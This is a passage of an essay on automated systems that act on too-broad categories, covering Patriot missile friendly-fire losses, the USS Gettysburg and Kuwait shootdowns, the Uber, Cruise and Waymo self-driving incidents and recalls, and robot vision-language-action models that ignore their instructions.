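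The soldiers were fully trained by the Army's standard, but they had practised on generic threats and had little practice recognising false alarms. Hawley found that earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

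Narrower criteria would probably have prevented the launch. If the Tornado's flight path had not matched them, its failure to answer the identification signal would have left it only unidentified, and the self-defence rule would not have applied. Nobody outside the two militaries can check this, because neither the criteria in use nor a version limited to Iraqi missiles is public.

The same change would not have fixed any of the faults in the table. The Tornado would still have flown with a failed transponder through the arc of fire of an isolated battery, and a jet whose descent resembled an Iraqi missile's would have been in just as much danger. Safer routes, like the fence around a minefield, would have protected aircraft however the computer classified them.

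The board asked for research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and for closer coordination over airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. None of the board's recommendations in the public summary narrows Patriot's criteria, presumably because the system belongs to the Americans.

### What the Americans found

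US Central Command, which ran the war, announced its own finding on 14 May 2004, the same day the British report came out. It attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It said the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined.

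The two inquiries agree on most of the facts. Both concluded that the transponder had failed and that the crew had followed the rules, but the British board counted the rules themselves among the causes, along with the missile criteria and the training. The short American news release may leave out much of what the investigators thought, but its emphasis on the transponder is misleading. The transponder failure explains why nothing stopped the computer from classifying the Tornado as a missile, but not why an ordinary descent towards an air base matched the missile criteria.

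The crew followed procedure, so they are not to blame for killing two allies. But the deaths are evidence against the procedure, because another trained crew following it in the same position is likely to do the same.

In a briefing, the Army urged commanders to operate Patriot manually, avoid isolated batteries and set aside safe areas for friendly aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army also acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises in the region.

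### The F/A-18 lost ten days later

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* in an F/A-18. Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's version, in which a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The agreement made everyone more confident. Central Command did not explain why they had all misidentified the jet.

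Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different explanation. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile where there was no object. The interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker as it approached, and found the F/A-18 nearby. But ten years earlier, Hawley had written that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself, which is closer to Central Command's version.

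If interference was the cause, this was a recognition error, and a narrower definition of a ballistic missile would not have reliably prevented it, because a false track can have any speed and direction. Interference would also explain why agreement between the batteries was such weak evidence of a real missile. Suppose each battery reports a false missile once in a thousand occasions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong at the same time once in a million occasions, but if the same interference affects both, this will happen up to once in a thousand.

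People also made mistakes at the launch. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check the target again before firing. But the batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires at a ballistic missile unless an operator intervenes. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the batteries wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The first available launcher then fired automatically. According to Hawley, the officer either had forgotten or did not know that the computers were in automatic mode.

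Central Command says instead that the command centre ordered the launch. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, whereas it had found no violation in the Tornado case. Its spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which he considered unfair.

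The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This removed most of the risk to friendly aircraft, but also most of Patriot's value, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that had to be intercepted by Patriot, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence.

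### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board examined these accidents together in its 2005 review. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Hawley counted eleven engagements by US units, and the other two destroyed the Tornado and the F/A-18.

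The error rate was tiny relative to the number of flights, at one aircraft lost for every 20,500 sorties, but it was 18% relative to the number of engagements. The Felixer's figures in the desert differed in the same way. With about 60 batteries deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

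If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, about 0.2% of its engagements would have been with friendly aircraft. The board said that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust its software, would suit such a heavy attack. This way of operating was poorly suited to a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

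The review also found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An aircraft failing to answer Mode 4 was clearly not unusual, although the British ministry had spoken of "unique circumstances" in the Tornado case, according to Flight International (2004). Another finding was that Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share information well enough to build a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone".

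The board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, more control for Patriot's operators, and a fix for the IFF problems. Its public summary does not discuss how broad the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were, which the British had criticised eight months earlier. The full report is classified and may discuss this.

The recommendation to give operators more control proved hard to carry out. Hawley wrote that simulated friendly-fire losses and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested new Patriot software and an enlarged command post in 2006. He blamed poor training as well as technical faults such as dropped tracks. By 2017, he reported that crews learned to question the system's classifications and that the Army accepted the system could be wrong, although training was still too short.

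### From USS Gettysburg to Kuwait

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

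The Houthi movement in Yemen had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night. *Gettysburg*'s crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The mistake was easier to make near a carrier, because a jet coming in to land flies towards the ship, as an anti-ship missile does.

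The ship's IFF worked only intermittently, and a data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had broken down repeatedly. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was faulty, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, because a helicopter was landing. The Navy later traced part of the IFF problem to software used across the fleet and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' Aegis combat system.

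People also made mistakes. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. A military lawyer on the group's staff noticed that a supposed missile carried the marking of a friendly aircraft, and then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire.

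Breaking Defense (2025) reported that investigators put most of the blame on the captain, who lost his command, and criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. They judged *Gettysburg*'s captain and crew much more harshly than the Patriot crew was judged in 2004. The captain had more information, and investigators concluded that, taken together, it did not support the decision to shoot. The evidence therefore suggests that sensors, software and people all failed. Nobody has publicly said that the ship's criteria for a cruise missile were too broad, although the Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions.

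Another friendly-fire incident occurred in Kuwait at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, when Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es taking part in the campaign against Iran. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that all six crew members ejected and survived. Central Command said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones had been attacking at the time. Coyle's observation that any aircraft must be friendly would have been a dangerous rule to follow during such an attack.

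Valduga (2026) reported in September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that Congressional Research Service data still list all three jets as losses to friendly fire. In its first statement, Central Command left the cause to an investigation. It did not say whether the jets' transponders were working or how the Kuwaitis had classified them, so there is no basis yet for blaming the rule, the sensors or the people who fired.

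## Self-driving cars and the things they are programmed to disregard

Unlike a Patriot battery, which holds its fire until an object fits its rule for a missile, a self-driving car has to respond to its surroundings all the time. Most of what its sensors detect should not make it brake, including shadows, drifting plastic bags, steam from a manhole and stray radar echoes. A car that braked hard for each of them would throw its passengers forward and might be hit from behind. Engineers therefore give the car a rule for what to disregard. If that rule covers something dangerous, the car drives on when it should stop.

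Even rare false alarms add up. Suppose a car assesses 1,000 objects a minute and wrongly treats one in 100,000 as an emergency. It will brake hard for nothing once every hundred minutes on average. Its designers can require stronger evidence before it brakes, but then it will react late to some real hazards and miss others.

When Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads, it worried that false alarms would make them brake needlessly, and its precaution against this played a part in a death. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists 37 crashes and other incidents involving the cars between September 2016 and March 2018 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not record how many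 of these followed needless braking, and ordinary cars get hit from behind too.

### Less than six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crossing. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h) and hit and killed her. The Uber employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down until about a second before the impact.

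The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was a little over 100 metres away. The car could have stopped in time by braking at less than 2 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely have noticed.

The software first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. It changed course or braked only if the predicted path crossed the car's own. NTSB investigators reconstructed how the software classified Herzberg and predicted her path.

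| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
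| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A computer needs at least two positions to work out which way something is moving. Uber's software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class, so it usually treated Herzberg as standing still. When a class lasted long enough for the software to detect movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, so it still did not predict that she would walk across the road.

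The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other". It treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. That is sensible for a traffic cone or a bag caught on a kerb, but bad for an object that the software has just classified as a vehicle, because a label that keeps changing shows that the software has not reliably identified the object.

NTSB investigators wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but they qualified this elsewhere in the same account. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing and never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but it might have predicted that she would cross if it had continuously classified her as one and measured her speed.

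The software made a recognition error when it failed to identify a woman with a bicycle, and a better classifier might have prevented that. But it had detected an object for more than five seconds. The rules for handling uncertain objects were a specification error, because they allowed the car to disregard anything it could not classify consistently. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, so the car could have predicted the woman's path even without a consistent classification.

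### One second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had detected Herzberg fully in the car's lane, and there was no longer room to steer around her. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking more abruptly than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert that it had begun.

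Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. After the one-second delay, the software applied its strongest permitted braking only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at about 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit Herzberg.

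Immediate braking might have saved her. The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. Tempe police calculated that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly. Uber's rule treated all unavoidable collisions alike, although impact speed can determine whether a pedestrian survives. The company later changed this rule too, so that the car brakes as hard as permitted even when it can only make a crash less severe.

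The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, the simulation suggests that a production car of the time could have responded to her without a one-second delay.

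The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe. Uber was relying on the operator's attention when it allowed its software to disregard so much.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

A self-driving car also classifies events, such as a collision, a closed lane or an ambulance coming up behind, and has a programmed response to each class. A category of events can be too broad in the same way as a category of objects.

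On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her as well and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with injuries.

Cruise commissioned an outside inquiry, for which the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes. Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before the collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The car then wrongly classed the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it did not make the emergency stop the situation required.

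Two further errors kept the car moving. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that, because of a location error, the software did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Given that position, pulling over would have achieved very little even if nobody had been hurt. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side from the impact until the car stopped, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track her. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors.

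Pulling over after a minor collision keeps the car from blocking the lane, holding up ambulances or being hit by another vehicle. But the rule used the location of the impact as a proxy for whether the car could safely move. Correcting the recognition error that mistook a frontal collision for a side one would have helped this woman, but it would not have made the rule safe, because a cyclist in a side collision can also end up under the wheels. The category "collisions after which the car may move" needed to exclude any collision in which someone was, or might be, under the car.

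Cruise recalled the software on 7 November 2023. A US car-safety recall need not involve a garage visit, since the manufacturer of a driverless fleet can send out new software. In a letter about its own investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, says the fault could make the car pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. The recall affected 950 vehicles, and Cruise stated that with the update the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October.

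A car that wrongly stops after a harmless bump delays traffic until somebody arrives, which is much less serious than wrongly moving and possibly killing a person. The update came too late to save the company's business. GM shut down the robotaxi service while investigations continued, and Koopman (2024) records that Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and then cut 24% of its workforce.

### Waymo's utility pole, gates and chains

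Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has filed several recalls involving objects or events that its cars wrongly disregarded. Manufacturers must describe each fault and its remedy to NHTSA on a standard form, so these cases are unusually well documented, although the descriptions are short and written by the companies.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

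- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. Such a score would help a car that has to drive through leaves and over litter, but a wooden pole does not belong in the same class as a cardboard box.

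*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post on the recall, points out that the low damage score for poles passed peer review, simulation and road testing, and that only a crash revealed the problem. The four conditions partly explain why. Most poles stand behind a kerb, which the map would show as a hard edge, and a car driving down the middle of an alley would pass the pole without touching it. The wrong score caused no crash until the other protections were all missing at once. Waymo updated the software's response to poles and added hard edges to its maps, which made two of the four conditions less likely.

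Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions between its self-driving cars and objects such as chains and gates. A chain strung across a driveway is harder to detect than a pole, and a gate may look like part of a fence until the car is close. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it of nine more. None of the 16 injured anyone. Waymo attributes the collisions either to how its system detected the object or to how it responded. The cars may have failed to detect the object, which would be a recognition error, or detected it and disregarded it, which would be a specification error. The 16 collisions may include both kinds of error.

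In November 2024, Waymo released the software that it counts as the remedy, and every car had it by 26 December. The company claims only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. It filed the recall in May 2025, when no car still had the faulty software.

### School buses and a rule about getting out of the way

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began stopping for these buses and then driving on before the arm retracted.

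The cause was a rule that Waymo's cars should not impede priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on to clear the way. The category of blocking a bus therefore included waiting while a bus picked up children.

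The courtesy rule had been in the software for some time without causing this. The trouble began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the rule began to match situations it had not matched before. An engineer who checked only the rule about priority vehicles would have found it unchanged.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The update gave staying still for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

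Another such incident, on 12 January 2026, weeks after the remedy, had nothing to do with the priority rule. A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

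In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. These statements could both be true if the update left other faults that Waymo dealt with only in the spring. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

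### Floods, road works and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and went in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the fault as slowing but not stopping on faster roads. Slowing down is the right response to a large puddle, but the car did the same for a flood it had identified as possibly too deep.

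Waymo first changed its maps and weather controls so that cars would avoid places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It did not change how the cars responded to flooding. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still working on the final remedy.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was going on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car trying to avoid another hazard may have treated the closed lane as a safe place to escape to.

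By the end of June, all of Waymo's driverless cars had software that was meant to recognise the zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down if the car might be inside one. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June. The problem recurred when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Three more did so on 9 November, after Waymo had tightened the limits on where its cars could drive. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports these figures in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, its account of the new recall documents.

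California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Engadget reported, and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported on 20 November that the company was still working on a remedy.

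A second recall on the same day concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car correctly stopped at an officer's signal, but cross traffic then hid the officer. When the junction ahead cleared, the car set off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo said the system did not fully retain the command once the officer was out of sight.

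Uber's software had much the same fault eight years earlier. It discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when it reclassified her, while Waymo's discarded an order when the person who gave it disappeared behind traffic. In both cases, the software treated a gap in its information as if nothing important had come before. On 6 November, Waymo finished updating its cars to correct the fault.

### Single failures and crash rates

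None of these cases shows how safe self-driving cars are overall. Human drivers also hit poles, drive into floods and pass school buses. In the Austin incident, the NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the stopped bus, including the Waymo car. Four of the others passed while the Waymo car was waiting.

A fair comparison needs the number of crashes per mile on similar roads, and Waymo publishes figures of this kind. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* lists the company's claims of 80% fewer crashes causing injury, 91% fewer causing serious injury and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. The two pedestrian figures are consistent, since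 one twelfth of the human rate is a reduction of about 92%.

These are a company's claims about its own product, and they deserve less confidence than an official or independent comparison would. Much of the result depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo chooses the cities and roads its cars use and keeps them away from some bad weather, so comparing them with a national average that includes icy country roads would overstate their safety. Unreported crashes bias the comparison against Waymo, because people often settle a minor bump without telling anyone, whereas a robotaxi company has records of almost everything its cars touch. Counting only crashes with injuries reduces this bias but does not remove it.

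If the claims are roughly right, the recalled faults did not make Waymo's cars more dangerous than human drivers on average. Most of the faults would have had little effect on injury rates anyway.

| Fault | Recall filed | Cars affected | Collisions linked to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility poles | June 2024 | 672 | 1 |
| Gates and chains | May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 |
| School buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 0 |
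| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | None listed |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | None listed |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 0 |
| Officers directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 |

The number of cars affected mostly reflects how fast the fleet has grown, because a shared software fault usually affects every driverless car the company has, whether the fault is trivial or serious. The figures for the two latest recalls come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

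An average over all driving can hide a serious fault in a rare situation, just as thousands of passing mice and vehicles made the Felixer cat trap's specificity look better. A robotaxi rarely encounters a school bus with its stop arm out, so it could pass every one illegally and still have an excellent crash rate until it hit a child. The rate of illegal passes per stopped bus would be more informative. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the company's filing does not give the numbers.

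Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars have a lower death rate than ordinary traffic. In the United States, a little over one person dies in traffic for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, at the 95% confidence level, that its rate was lower. Strictly speaking, it would have to start again after a major software change, because the new version might behave differently. The school bus fault was introduced by a change of this kind.

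Injuries accumulate faster than deaths, and they are also being investigated. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA and the NTSB opened inquiries. One collision cannot disprove a claim about averages, and investigators have not yet said whether a human driver would have avoided it.

A software fault can also affect many cars in a fleet, whereas a driver who misreads a row of cones usually makes that mistake alone. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on a single day because they all ran the same software. Shared software also lets a company correct the whole fleet quickly. Waymo put its school bus update on more than 3,000 cars in less than two weeks, faster than any authority could retrain that many human drivers.

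## Robots told in ordinary words what to handle

Waymo's engineers could find the rule that caused its school bus fault, so they could correct the fault by ranking one rule above another. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may have no such rule. If its owner tells it to "clear the rubbish off the table", the word "rubbish" determines what the robot removes, just as a minimum weight determines what sets off a landmine.

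Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, one part of the network divides the images into small patches and converts the patches and the words into lists of numbers. Another part starts with random movements and uses those numbers to adjust them, in several steps, into a short sequence for the arm to carry out. The cameras then take new pictures and the process repeats.

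The network first learns from pictures and text what many words refer to. Engineers then train it on recordings of a robot doing tasks, each paired with an instruction. Nobody has to write down what counts as rubbish. If the people who made the recordings threw away crumpled paper and kept flat paper, the robot may learn to do the same, but engineers can't look up which objects it will treat as rubbish. They have to put objects in front of it and see what it does, as with the camera version of the Felixer.

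### A cup, a receipt and a pill

Suppose the table holds a half-full paper cup of coffee, a receipt and a crumpled tissue with a pill inside.

| Object | What the camera shows | What the word "rubbish" leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | A paper cup with some coffee in it | Whether the owner is coming back to finish it |
| Receipt | A small printed slip | Whether she means to return what she bought |
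| Tissue | A crumpled tissue | That she wrapped tonight's pill in it |

The robot could identify the cup and the receipt perfectly and still be wrong to throw them away. Whether they are rubbish depends on the owner's plans, which the camera cannot see. More training pictures of cups would not solve this, because an identical cup on a neighbour's table might be rubbish. The tissue adds a recognition problem, since the robot does not detect the pill in it. Even if it did, it would still need to know whether the owner had set the pill aside or thrown it out.

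### Asking for milk and getting ketchup

Researchers have mostly tested robots on words with much clearer meanings, such as "milk" and "ketchup". The robots often pick up the wrong object anyway.

Many of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In its object suite, the arm must put a named grocery item in a basket, with other groceries nearby. Each scene has one target during training, and the standard test uses the same scenes and instructions with the objects moved very slightly. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that success rates above 90% on this test mostly reflect memorisation.

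Researchers instructed a robot arm to pick up the salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for the empty spot and closed its gripper. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". These were individual demonstrations, so they do not show how often such errors happen.

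*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often on the object suite with a blank instruction as with a real one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original target. Adding distracting objects did little harm to five of the models, including π0, the predecessor of π0.5, but moving the target made performance drop significantly. An arm that returns to a memorised place will not be distracted by extra objects elsewhere on the table.

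Two studies tested which object a robot arm goes for when its instruction changes. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes and recorded which objects the gripper touched. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept each scene fixed, changed the instruction to name another visible object within reach, and recorded which object the arm clearly approached or tried to handle. They also ran the test on physical robots in six scenes.

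| Study and setting | Model | Requested object | Original target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, simulation | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| Fang and colleagues, simulation | π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

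The two results for π0.5 in simulation differ partly because Fang and colleagues included other kinds of task. When their tasks simply named a different object, π0.5 touched the requested object 11.4% of the time, close to the 13.0% that Jiang and colleagues found.

The arms usually performed the wrong task competently. On the physical robot, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 model completed the original task in 90.8% of the trials in which it had not been asked to.

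### Why the scene outweighs the word

Fang and colleagues explain the problem with a formula for the probability of an action *a*, given what the robot observes, *o*, and the instruction, *l*:

P(*a* | *o*, *l*) ∝ P(*a* | *o*) × P(*l* | *a*, *o*).

The first factor on the right is how likely the action is from the picture alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. In their own tests on a physical arm, they trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and, in most scenes, one demonstration of each of two others. A model that learned only those proportions would favour the main task over either of the others by 20 to 1. The instruction would have to fit one of the other tasks more than 20 times better to change what the arm did. Real networks do not calculate this explicitly, and π0.5 had also learned from much earlier data, but the formula shows how lopsided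 training can outweigh the wording of an instruction.

One of their scenes had three identical white cups in a row, and the main task was to pick up the middle one. The arm touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when they asked for the left one and 30% when they asked for the right one. They ran ten trials per instruction, so these figures are rough.

Other results suggest that a model relies on instructions only where its training has made them necessary. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when every instruction was a generic command such as "do something", a modified π0 still succeeded in 96.2% of trials on LIBERO's object suite but only 5.4% on its goal suite. The goal suite uses one scene for many different tasks, so the model cannot tell from the picture alone what to do.

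Fang and colleagues also removed the original target from some scenes. Across three models, the arm then touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%. The models could often find that object, but they had been directing the arm to the familiar one instead.

Even a few demonstrations that add variety can help. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 in a scene where it learned to put a cup somewhere other than a basket. With no demonstrations of putting the cup in the basket, it succeeded at that task in none of ten trials. With two, it succeeded in eight. Two demonstrations helped less with picking up the right-hand cup, raising the score from zero to two out of ten.

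They also developed a correction that needs no new demonstrations of the requested tasks. It computes one movement with the instruction and another without it, treats the difference as the effect of the words, and enlarges that difference. The best version raised the share of simulated trials in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3%, but the arm still touched the original target in 52.2% of trials.

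These experiments used publicly available models, mostly after training on a narrow set of tasks. A robot trained on many instructions per scene might do much better. But anyone who adapts a general model to one kitchen or factory by recording the same few jobs repeatedly may see similar problems.

### An ignored word and a misunderstood one

A robot told to clear away rubbish may throw out a receipt because it interprets "rubbish" too broadly. It may also be repeating what it usually does at that table, regardless of the instruction. Changing the instruction can distinguish the two. If the robot makes the same movements when its owner asks it to leave the receipt and remove the cup, its interpretation of "rubbish" is not the immediate problem.

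*FIT-MAC* (2026) describes an error in interpreting an instruction, made by a system in which a vision-language model chooses the object and a separate component moves the arm. Told to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box, the model chose the bowl next to the ramekin, and the arm grasped it correctly. In another trial, the model chose the correct bowl but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it. Better training in grasping might have fixed the second failure but would not have fixed the first.

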